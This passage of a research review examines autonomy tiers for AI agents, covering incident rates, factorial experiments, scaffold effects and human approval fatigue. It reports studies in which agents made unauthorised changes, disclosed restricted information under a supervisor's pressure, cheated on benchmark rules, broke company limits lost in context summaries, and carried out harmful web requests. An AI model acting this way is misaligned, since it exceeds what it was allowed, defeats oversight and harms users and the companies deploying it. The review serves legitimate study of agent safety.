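tasks in each tier. They would then expect about 24 serious failures in the lower tier and 47 in the higher one. A developer with a popular agent could collect that many tasks, but the most useful comparison, between tiers *within* each model and set of permissions, would take many times more.

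Records of near misses would help too. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the chance of a failure, P(*F*), from the chance that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation *A*:

P(harm) = P(*F*) × P(harm | *F*, *A*).

If an agent tries to delete the wrong table and a person refuses permission, *F* has occurred without harm. A public incident database would probably omit it. With only the harmful cases, nobody could tell whether a tier is safer because its agents make fewer mistakes or because people catch more of them. The paper recommends working with the companies that deploy AI systems, because their audit logs are the most direct source of these figures.

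### Usage data from developers

AI developers have much of the missing information, but what they have published so far can't be combined well enough to calculate failure rates by tier.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), which comes from the insurance industry, divides an index of incidents by an index of use, each built from several measures. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by over 80%. The decline held in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two measures. However, the incident index mixes news reports and lawsuits with banned accounts and moderation reports, some of which count harm that a company prevented. Trout and colleagues call its validity weak, and neither index separates systems by autonomy.

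Data from a single developer can be much more detailed. In the study that scored tool calls for risk and autonomy, Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Time is an awkward unit because a faster model does the same work in a shorter turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts actions instead. In about 400,000 interactive sessions, each user instruction led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

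Counting actions would suit a test of tiers, but the sample leaves out sessions that run without anyone typing instructions. Anthropic describes these as a substantial share of activity, and they probably include much of the most autonomous use. For agents that customers build on its models, Anthropic can see tool calls from thousands of businesses but can't reliably link them into sessions. Of the calls it sampled, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper limit, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

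The choice of unit can reverse the answer. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares use of OpenAI's agent, Codex, with use of ChatGPT. Among people with personal accounts, fewer than 1% of active users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet it produced 16.5% of the output tokens (the small pieces of text a model writes). The last column shows the result of using each share as *q* in the formula above, with the 242 high-autonomy and 453 low-autonomy incidents. This is only an illustration, because it uses Codex to represent all high-autonomy use and ChatGPT to represent all low-autonomy use.

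| Accounts | Unit of use | Codex share | Relative failure rate at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Active users | Under 1% | Over 50 |
| Personal | Output tokens | 16.5% | 2.7 |
| Organisations | Active users | 17.3% | 2.6 |
| Organisations | Output tokens | 63.3% | 0.3 |

These figures are not estimates of real failure rates, because the incidents involve many companies' products over a decade and many people use both ChatGPT and Codex. The product's name is also an unreliable indicator of autonomy, since only 60.3% of Codex turns used a tool, and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns did too. But the table shows that autonomous systems appear more dangerous when incidents are measured per user in organisations, and safer when they are measured per token in the same organisations.

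An agent's hours of work may be the closest equivalent to miles driven. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026, while those at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day by running several agents at once. They left unattended batch jobs out of these hours and did not report failures with them.

The closest thing to failure rates by tier comes from Anthropic's explanation of why it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Anthropic had a model grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Grades of 7 or above cover damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harmful actions at that level that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A scheme that treats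 less human approval as more dangerous would have predicted the opposite.

Both percentages apply only to flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data. If the safety system had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the rates among all sessions would be at least 0.063% and 0.072%, so the order could reverse. Auto mode also has its own automated check, so the figures compare two safeguards rather than supervision with no supervision. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a third mode that bypasses permission checks, and Anthropic gave no harm rate for it. If the company published how many sessions ran in each mode, how many it flagged and how many caused serious harm, other researchers could start to calculate failure rates by level of autonomy for at least one product.

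## Testing permissions, constraints and components separately

A Cursor agent deleted PocketOS's database, but the report of the incident can't show how much the agent's powerful access token and the lack of supervision each contributed. A tier that combines the two can't show this either. Researchers can separate such factors by changing one at a time while keeping the model and the job the same.

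### Three factors in one experiment

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, gave agents ordinary jobs in simulated workplaces, such as sorting a mailbox or preparing a software release. Each job came with limits, for example that the agent must wait for confirmation before deleting anything, and the agent always had an acceptable way to proceed. The researchers varied three factors, each with two settings:

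- **Goal pressure.** Half of the runs added urgency, such as a deadline, without changing what the agent was allowed to do.
- **Constraints.** In half of the runs, the limits stayed visible throughout. In the others, the scaffold replaced the earlier conversation with a summary that kept the goal but left out the limits.
- **Opportunity.** In half of the runs, a tool that could break the limits became available partway through.

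A factorial design tests every combination of settings, here 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. With five models, six kinds of job and five repeats, that made

8 × 5 × 6 × 5 = 1,200

runs. Each run provides evidence about all three factors, and the design can also show whether the effect of one factor depends on another. A run counted as a violation only if the agent made an unauthorised change that took effect.

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
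|---|---|---|
| Limits visible | 0% | 9.33% |
| Limits missing | 0% | 55.00% |

Removing the limits raised the violation rate by 45.67 points when a forbidden action was available, and by nothing when it wasn't. Statisticians call this an interaction, and they measure it by subtracting one effect from the other:

(55.00 − 9.33) − (0 − 0) = 45.67 points.

Across all 1,200 runs, removing the limits raised the rate by an average of 22.8 points. This average hides the interaction, because the increase was 0 points in one situation and 45.67 in the other. Adding up separate risk scores for tool access and missing rules would hide it too.

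The two zeros are true by definition, since an agent can't complete a forbidden action that doesn't exist. They show what a permission can guarantee, but not how an agent behaves when it has the choice.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, tasks in a simulated bank with a $1,000 limit on transfers. With payment tools, the models broke the limit or tried to in up to 85% of runs, depending on the scenario. Without tools, they couldn't transfer anything, so their written answers are more informative. Llama never recommended breaking the limit when it had no tools, but with tools it broke the limit or tried to in 63% of even the plainest scenarios, which a test of its written answers alone would have missed.

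### Deadlines and orders

Goal pressure made little difference on average, raising the violation rate in Ying and colleagues' experiment from 14.5% to 17.7%. But half of the runs in that average had no forbidden action available. The published totals imply these rates for the other half:

| | Normal conditions | Urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Limits visible | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Limits missing | 49.3% | 60.7% |

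Urgency had almost no effect when the limits were visible, and possibly a moderate effect when they were missing. The 11.4-point rise in the bottom row has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the change for individual models ranged from −6.7 to +26.6 points.

Social pressure had much larger effects in *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on 210 tasks under 16 combinations of a supervisor's behaviour, messages from other agents, and the agent's memories of earlier work. Agents disclosed information without authorisation in 16.5% of runs with no bad influences, 60.1% with two and 50.3% with all three, so these effects don't simply add up either.

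The two experiments probably got different results because they tested different kinds of pressure. Ying and colleagues added deadlines and similar demands. In Luo and colleagues' tasks, the bad supervisor could ask the agent to skip approval or hand over restricted material. An agent may keep to its limits under a deadline but still obey an order to break them.

### How agents lose their rules

Ying and colleagues then tried ten new kinds of job, all of which were urgent, left out the limits and made a forbidden action available. Agents committed violations in 62% of 250 runs. When the researchers put the limits back and changed nothing else, the rate fell to 0%. But in the first six kinds of job, agents broke visible rules in 28 of the 300 runs where they could, so such rules don't guarantee compliance.

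The violation rate still depended on the model when the limits were missing. In the ten new jobs, it was 30% for hy4-preview and 92% for minimax-m2.7, although both had the same tools and the same summary.

Summarising did not cause violations by itself. On four of the new jobs, agents committed violations in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the limits and in none when it included them. These four had the highest violation rates of the ten jobs, so 87% is not typical.

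*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still follow a rule after their earlier context is summarized. Models wrote the summaries, so any loss of the rule was not a deliberate removal by researchers. Seven models received a rule, did some other work, and then received a request that would break the rule. They never broke it while it was visible, but did so in 30% of runs after a summary. Models that had never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, so losing the rule mostly moved agents back towards what they would have done without it.

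After a summary, violations rose most for company policies, such as a spending limit. The increase was 50 points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing personal data, which models often follow anyway. A risk officer therefore can't assume that a model that generally behaves well will follow a rule that exists only in one company.

The model that writes the summary can affect the violation rate more than the model that acts. In a smaller test of five company policies, GLM-5.1 committed violations in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. Recording only the acting model would miss this difference.

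Chen forced the summaries to be very short, which probably made the losses worse. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied longer programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, although the scaffold's prompt included an instruction to keep important constraints. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of users' requests for features but 36.8% of their instructions about what not to do or touch. Salle and colleagues suggest that models keep the information they need to continue the job, and they can continue without these prohibitions.

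A rough calculation combines these figures. If summaries lost 36.8% of the limits, and agents broke missing and visible limits at the rates in the first experiment, the overall violation rate would be

0.368 × 55.00% + 0.632 × 9.33% ≈ 26%.

The studies used different models and jobs, so this is only an illustration. Lost rules also can't explain every violation, because in Salle and colleagues' tests, cheating began before the first summary.

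### Why web agents refused less than the models inside them

Scaffolds can also change how a model responds to a plainly harmful request. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added the parts of a web-browsing agent to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, step by step. They gave each version the same ten harmful requests, three times each, and relied mainly on people to judge the responses.

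| Version | Clear refusals |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 100% |
| With the user's goal in the system prompt | 93.3% |
| With the goal there and a whole plan written at once | 83.3% |
| With the goal there and one action at a time | 73.3% |
| The same, with a view of web pages and past actions | 53.3% |

Chiang and colleagues suggest that safety training rarely prepares models for harmful goals in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. They also suggest that a harmful task can look innocent when the model considers only the next click.

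These parts also interacted. Having the model choose one action at a time had no effect when the goal appeared only in the user's message, but it cut clear refusals by 20 points when the goal was also in the system prompt. Adding a list of available browser actions made no difference by itself.

Each row represents only 30 runs of the same ten requests, and the gap between writing a whole plan and acting step by step is three runs. Chiang and colleagues also didn't use a factorial design, which would have tested every combination of parts. They added the view of web pages last, and it might have had a different effect without the other parts.

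Fewer refusals didn't always lead to more harm. The complete agent carried out 33.3% of the harmful requests on imitation websites. On real websites, it clearly refused only 10.0% but carried out 3.3%, probably because it struggled with the more complicated pages. A more capable agent would not have this difficulty, so it could do more harm.

### Later tests of the same parts

Later studies retested some of these parts, with mixed results. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents against both harmful requests from users and misleading content on web pages. Keeping the user's goal in view helped agents resist the misleading content. Removing a reminder of the goal from one agent's planning instructions lowered the share of remaining attacks stopped at the planning stage from 71% to 54%. Giving another agent's planner the user's original words raised its share from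 19% to 44%. Together with the GPT-4o results, this suggests that a prominent goal protects honest users but may also help malicious ones.

Rephrasing the user's request can also have either effect. It lowered clear refusals by 13.3 points in Chiang and colleagues' complete agent. But in Wu and colleagues' tests, an agent stopped 76% of harmful requests at this stage when its instructions for interpreting them were detailed, and 54% when they were less detailed. A diagram showing a "goal interpreter" would not show these differences.

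The finding about the list of actions may not hold for other models. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Specifications Matter* that a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. They also measured how well a signal inside the model separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding a role and instructions for using tools lowered the score from 0.927 to 0.891, and adding descriptions of the tools lowered it to 0.740. Rewriting those descriptions as plain text instead of structured code raised it to 0.885. Two other small models showed a similar pattern. So merely describing tools to a model may weaken its refusals, and the format of the description can matter more than what the tools do.

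In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models in five scientific scaffolds. One scaffold, DrugAgent, raised the share of requests that GPT-5.2 fulfilled at least once in three attempts from 2% to 72%. For the newer GPT-6-Luna, the share was 4% with or without DrugAgent. Under adversarial prompting, however, GPT-6-Luna complied with 2% of requests by itself and 8% to 30% inside the scaffolds. Switching off tools or memory in two of the scaffolds changed those results by only a few percentage points, so Lee and colleagues could not say which part was responsible for the increase.

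The GPT-4o figures are therefore best read as results for one model of its time. Scaffolds can also weaken refusals in several newer models, but the size of the effect and the parts responsible vary.

### Matching the factors to tier criteria

The experiments used different names for their factors than tier schemes use for their criteria. The next table pairs them where possible.

| Factor | Closest tier criterion | Measured effect | Source |
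|---|---|---|---|
| A forbidden action is available | Tool use and permissions | Violations rise from 0% to 9% with limits visible, and from 0% to 55% with limits missing | Ying and colleagues |
| Limits are missing | Approval rules, if they exist only as text | Violations rise from 9% to 55% when a forbidden action is available | Ying and colleagues |
| The job is urgent | None | Violations rise by 1 point with limits visible and 11 with limits missing | Ying and colleagues |
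| The model acts step by step instead of writing a whole plan | Planning | Clear refusals fall by a further 10 points | Chiang and colleagues |
| The model sees web pages and its past actions | Who controls the order of steps | Clear refusals fall by 20 points | Chiang and colleagues |

Permissions are the best-supported predictor of safety, though part of their effect is true by definition because they limit what can go wrong. A risk officer can also read them before the agent runs. Whether the rules stay visible to the agent is another strong predictor, but few tier schemes record it. Two agents with the same tools, autonomy and planning could share a tier even if only one retains its rules after its context is summarized.

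The evidence on autonomy is weaker than it appears because, although many of the limits were instructions to wait for a person's approval, the experiments didn't compare software that enforces approval with software that doesn't. The difference could be large. Suppose two companies both state that a person approves every deletion. One company's software blocks each deletion until someone clicks a button, while the other company only puts the rule in its agent's instructions. The OECD's "human in the loop" class could describe both, but the second company's agent could delete something without approval if it lost or ignored the instruction.

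Where a rule is written can affect whether an agent follows it. Chen found that violations rose by 50 points after a summary when company policies came from the user's instructions, but didn't increase when the same policies were in a system prompt that the scaffold never summarised.

### Planning with the same actions available

Planning has the weakest support of the three main criteria. The comparison between whole plans and single steps used versions of GPT-4o that couldn't act on a web page, so it measured only what the model wrote. The result weakly suggests that looking further ahead makes a model more likely to refuse, whereas most schemes put agents that plan further in higher tiers. But the difference was only three runs, which is too small to support either that effect or the schemes' ordering.

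The planner's instructions may matter more than its structure. In an agent with a single planner, the planning stage stopped 70.3% of the harmful user requests that reached it, compared with 69.5% in an agent that divided the work among several roles. When Wu and colleagues removed cautionary phrases from both agents' instructions on a smaller set of tasks, the shares fell by 30 and 23 percentage points, respectively.

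Models with similar planning ability can also differ in safety. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both produced workable plans for robots more than 99% of the time, but GPT-5 scored 81.4% on the safety of those plans and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 56.7%. A scheme that rated only planning ability would put the two models in the same tier.

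A direct test would give one model the same tools, rules and approval settings, and change only whether it follows a fixed workflow, writes a whole plan first or chooses each step as it goes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in violations from 10% to 20%, researchers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.10)² ≈ 196

independent runs of each version. Testing whether an effect of that size depends on the agent's tools would take about four times as many runs in total. The researchers would also have to check that each agent really planned as instructed. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that when one component writes a plan and a generic ReAct agent carries it out, nothing in the design forces the agent to follow the plan.

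## Using a tier to decide how much oversight a system needs

A company usually has to set an agent's approval rules before anyone has run a controlled experiment on it. If it sorts agents into tiers, it can write one set of controls for each tier and look up the set that applies. This works only if the tier reflects how likely and how harmful the agent's mistakes are, and if the tier's controls catch them.

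### Capability as a ceiling on autonomy

At ExxonMobil, Zheng and colleagues give each system two ratings, one for capability (C1 to C5) and one for allowed autonomy (A1 to A5).

| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns and returns a result when called | "Hands on": people do the work and call the agent for small tasks |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | "Instructions on": the agent advises, and people carry out the advice |
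| 3 | Plans, calls tools and completes tasks that people define | "Eyes on": the agent acts under supervision |
| 4 | Completes open-ended work from a goal | "Mind on": people set goals and limits but don't approve steps |
| 5 | Monitors itself, adapts and runs a whole operation | "Mind off": people set policies only |

Because capability caps autonomy, reviewers look for

A = the largest *a* ≤ C at which the company accepts the risk.

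If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to run at A1 to A3. From A4 upwards nobody watches the individual steps, so an agent given a badly specified goal can do damage before anyone intervenes.

The drilling-data system is rated C4 but runs at A3, since staff can undo its repairs but an unsupervised reload could do damage. These two judgements conflict slightly, because a bad reload can lower the quality of the data without anyone noticing, and staff would not know to undo it. ExxonMobil also limits how often the agents can loop, passes the user's identity to each tool, and keeps an audit trail that cannot be altered.

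The engineering adviser helps staff who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can query databases, read equipment drawings and calculate what size of part a well needs. Zheng and colleagues rate it C3 with some signs of C4, because it sends each question to one specialist component instead of planning a job across several. It runs at A2, so engineers make the decisions and carry them out. Fixed software checks constrain its reasoning, and Zheng and colleagues would consider A3 for small, reversible tasks as those checks improve.

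Neither decision depends much on the exact capability rating. If another reviewer had rated the adviser C4, its ceiling would have risen from A3 to A4, but it would still run at A2, because its mistakes would be just as hard to reverse. Disagreements about capability matter only when a company wants to run a system at its ceiling. Zheng and colleagues leave a study of consistency to future work. It would therefore be more useful for that study to measure agreement on the allowed level than agreement on the capability rating.

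The ceiling fits simple automation poorly. A fraud detector that only recognises patterns would be C1, which limits it to working when a person calls it, but the OECD's example can freeze accounts by itself. A3 also covers more than "eyes on" suggests. An action qualifies if a person approves it, if it is reversible, or if some other safeguard limits the damage, so an auditor who sees "A3" still has to find out which of these applies.

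### Three risk tiers from twelve scores

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, take the opposite approach and combine many factors into one of three risk tiers. Reviewers score an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions. These include its autonomy, its authority to act, how many people a failure could affect, whether anyone can reverse its actions, and how sensitive its data is. Reviewers also choose one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. The rules are:

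- **Tier 1, low risk.** Every dimension scores 1, and the average is below 1.5.
- **Tier 2, medium risk.** The highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy levels 3 and 4 also move borderline cases here.
- **Tier 3, high risk.** Any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at autonomy level 5.

Liu and colleagues include the average to separate low risk from medium, but it never changes the result. If every score is 1, the average is also 1. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score above 1, which already rules out Tier 1. Apart from the adjustment for autonomy level, the whole calculation reduces to

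tier = max(*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*₁₂),

where each *d* is the score on one dimension. Of the 3¹² = 531,441 possible sets of scores, one gives Tier 1, 4,095 give Tier 2 and 527,345 give Tier 3. Real agents won't be spread evenly over these combinations, but Liu and colleagues' own seven examples are also crowded at the top, with none in Tier 1, three in Tier 2 and four in Tier 3. Four of the seven show how the rule works:

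| Example | Average | Dimensions with the highest score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete tool for programmers | 1.17 | Memory and data sensitivity (2) | 2 |
| Agent that makes purchases or payments | 1.25 | Autonomy, memory and data sensitivity (2) | 2 |
| Decision support, such as a clinical adviser | 1.42 | Data sensitivity (3) | 3 |
| Physical agent, such as a self-driving car | 1.92 | Autonomy, authority, reach of harm and reversibility (3) | 3 |

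Using the maximum makes sense because an average could hide one dangerous property among several harmless ones. Lacking long-term memory doesn't make a surgical robot safer, for example. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule might discourage risky but useful products. They argue that early warnings give developers time to build safeguards.

The drawback is that the tier doesn't show which property put a system there. The clinical adviser and the self-driving car both call for "rigorous" controls, such as third-party validation and continuous monitoring, although the adviser needs protection for patients' data and the car needs a way to stop. A hospital couldn't lower the adviser's tier by adding an approval step, because the data would keep it in Tier 3.

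Liu and colleagues did not test whether agents in higher tiers fail more often, or whether independent raters would give the same scores. They describe their scores as illustrative and list subjectivity as a limitation. Their examples show how this can affect an agent's tier. They expect autocomplete tools to be in Tier 1, but their own scoring puts one in Tier 2. They also give payment agents a 1 for authority to act, a score their rubric defines as "read-only or advisory". An agent with full authority to execute transactions should score 3, which would move it to Tier 3.

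### Certificates and liability

Tiers could also inform people outside the company that runs the agent. A developer seeking one of Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. A government institute, nonprofit or company would run private tests and issue the certificate if the evidence held up. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

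Such a certificate would limit autonomy without showing that the agent is safe. It would also depend on a limited number of tests, and after *n* independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, using the usual 95% confidence limit. An agent that asked for approval before all 300 consequential actions in a test might still skip approval 1% of the time. Inspectors could rely less on such tests where software enforces approval.

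Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief, proposes using levels to help decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. It draws on British law, under which a person is not liable for how an automated vehicle drives itself. Insurers compensate the victim quickly and can then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. For agents, liability would mostly stay with users at levels 1 to 3 and move towards developers at levels 4 and 5. Level 5 agents might be dangerous enough to justify strict liability, which doesn't require proof that anyone was careless.

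Interface wants both developers and users to keep some responsibility, because users might deploy highly autonomous agents recklessly if they expected developers to pay for the damage. It also notes that British law requires the authorities to approve automated vehicles in advance, while agents had no comparable system. Certificates could partly serve this purpose, but they would need to cover safety as well as autonomy.

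Interface hopes that assigning liability by level would encourage developers to add approval steps. It could also encourage token approval steps, because a developer might shift liability to users by adding a prompt that most people click through. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts look mainly at the log of the interaction to find where events departed from what the user had authorised. A log might show, for example, that the user had two seconds to read a page of commands. Logs would take longer to interpret than a level, but would be harder for a developer to manipulate by adding an approval button.

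### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues object to fully autonomous agents because they write and run their own code beyond preset limits. Developers can block a less autonomous agent from contacting outsiders, for instance, but a fully autonomous one could create unforeseen security breaches and might override human control. Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient, but they found no clear benefit that requires giving up *all* control. They think semi-autonomous agents balance benefits and risks better.

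Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a good argument for human judgement, but the people involved had independent evidence to check. A user who approves an agent's plan after reading only the agent's own summary has no such evidence.

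Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could help researchers understand human intelligence, or that it is necessary for artificial general intelligence, which could help solve problems such as hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over any such system. Feng and colleagues see two possible exceptions. Developing a fully autonomous agent may be justified in a closed environment where it can't affect the outside world, or when the material is so complex that human involvement makes the result worse.

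Neither exception fully answers Mitchell and colleagues' argument. A closed environment is itself a preset limit, and Feng and colleagues' most autonomous agents still have an emergency off switch. The second exception does challenge the assumption that more human involvement is always safer. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) argues more mildly that deploying fully autonomous agents in complex real-world settings is premature. Better evidence of reliability could overcome that objection, but not the argument that people should always keep some control.

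### Government guidance in 2026

Singapore's regulator, IMDA, treats what an agent can do and how independently it decides as separate questions. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), risk depends on the scope of an agent's actions, whether they are reversible, and the agent's autonomy. The framework describes four degrees of human involvement, adapted from Feng and colleagues, but it also ties approval to particular actions, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale.

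CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on 1 May with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. According to *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the agencies advise organisations to start with lower-risk tasks, allow more autonomy only as security controls mature, and keep people overseeing high-impact or irreversible actions.

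Rules for particular actions work better than a single tier for an agent with mixed permissions, such as the database agent. The company that owns it could later give it a payment tool and add a rule for payments, without having to decide whether the whole agent had moved up a tier.

### Whether approval catches mistakes

Even a well-placed approval step fails if the person approves everything. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". As a system does more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about the current situation, so they are least prepared when they have to take over.

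Agents send people a large volume of requests and information, and people who have to approve one action after another can develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading closely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents could learn to produce confident, easy-to-skim plans that make careless approval more likely.

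This position paper connects earlier research and has no experiment of its own. Much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation, chatbots and users' own reports, so it doesn't show how quickly people who supervise agents lose skill. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas users must authorise an agent's actions in the middle of a complicated plan. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because tired users may not read them.

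A tier that requires "human approval" doesn't specify how often the agent asks for it. A person can investigate three requests a day, but probably not 300. One possible solution is for the agent to ask only when something looks risky.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, tested this with 450 people in the United States. Each person provided real personal information, including facts they wanted to keep from the others in a simulated group chat. An agent then spoke for them in a conversation about work or a family trip. Some agents had access to all of this information, some only to the parts that weren't sensitive, and some to none. The agents also had one of three levels of autonomy:

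| Autonomy | When the user approves | Privacy concern | Trust | Users who noticed a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Before every message | Baseline | Baseline | 62% |
| Risk-contingent | When a detector flags sensitive information | 0.79 points lower | 0.49 points higher | 68% |
| Full | Never | No significant difference | No significant difference | 58% |

People with the risk-contingent agent also felt more in control than those who approved every message. Neither privacy concern nor trust followed the order of the autonomy levels, so more approval did not always reassure people in this study. But trust alone doesn't show that supervision works, because people can trust a system that leaks their secrets.

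The results for noticing leaks are much weaker. With about 50 people in each relevant group, the percentages correspond to 31, 34 and 29 people. Risk-contingent autonomy's 6-point advantage over constant approval has a margin of error of about 19 points and amounts to a difference of three people. The experiment doesn't show that asking less often helps people spot leaks.

Selective approval also depends on the detector. Zhang and colleagues' detector found 83.8% of the messages with sensitive information and rarely raised a false alarm. With selective approval, a person can stop a leak only if the detector flags it. If the percentages in the table applied to individual messages, this arrangement would catch

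0.838 × 68% ≈ 57%

of leaks, compared with 62% when people approve everything. These percentages count people, not messages, so this is only an illustration. The study also took just 12 to 15 minutes, so it couldn't show whether constant approval becomes less effective over a long day. That is the main reason to expect selective approval to do better.

Companies can measure how often their own reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in an agent's output, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest. Suppose an engineer catches 35 of 50 planted errors, or 70%. If 20 of the next 1,000 requests contain real mistakes of similar difficulty, about 6 will get through. This estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for the engineer's true rate is about 57% to 83%, but a company couldn't make even a rough estimate from knowing only that "a person approves each action". IMDA likewise advises organisations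 to monitor how often people override their agents and how quickly they respond.

If reviewers catch too few of the agent's mistakes, a company can group related actions into one review, rotate staff, or have reviewers write down their own decision before they see the agent's. It can also make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving actions quickly. Monitoring reviewers can cause problems too, because managers could use the data to judge employees' performance, and reviewers might start to aim for a good score instead of looking for real mistakes.

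### What to record beside the tier

A short record can preserve what a tier label leaves out. The example below is for an imaginary database agent.

| Record | What to include | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Every model that acts or summarises earlier work | Model X, version 2.1, for both jobs |
| Scaffold | The software version, and where it keeps the agent's rules | Version 5, with rules in a system prompt that it never summarises |
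| Permissions | What the agent can read, change, spend or delete | Reads all tables and reloads data, but can't delete |
| Approval points | Which actions need approval, who gives it, and whether software enforces it | The engineer on duty approves reloads, and the job scheduler blocks any others |
| Reversibility | What staff can undo, how quickly, and what they can't | Staff can restore tables for seven days, but can't recall reports already sent |
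| Test results | The date, tasks, number of runs and failures for this exact configuration | 400 runs in November with 3 unapproved reload attempts, all blocked; the engineer caught 35 of 50 planted errors |
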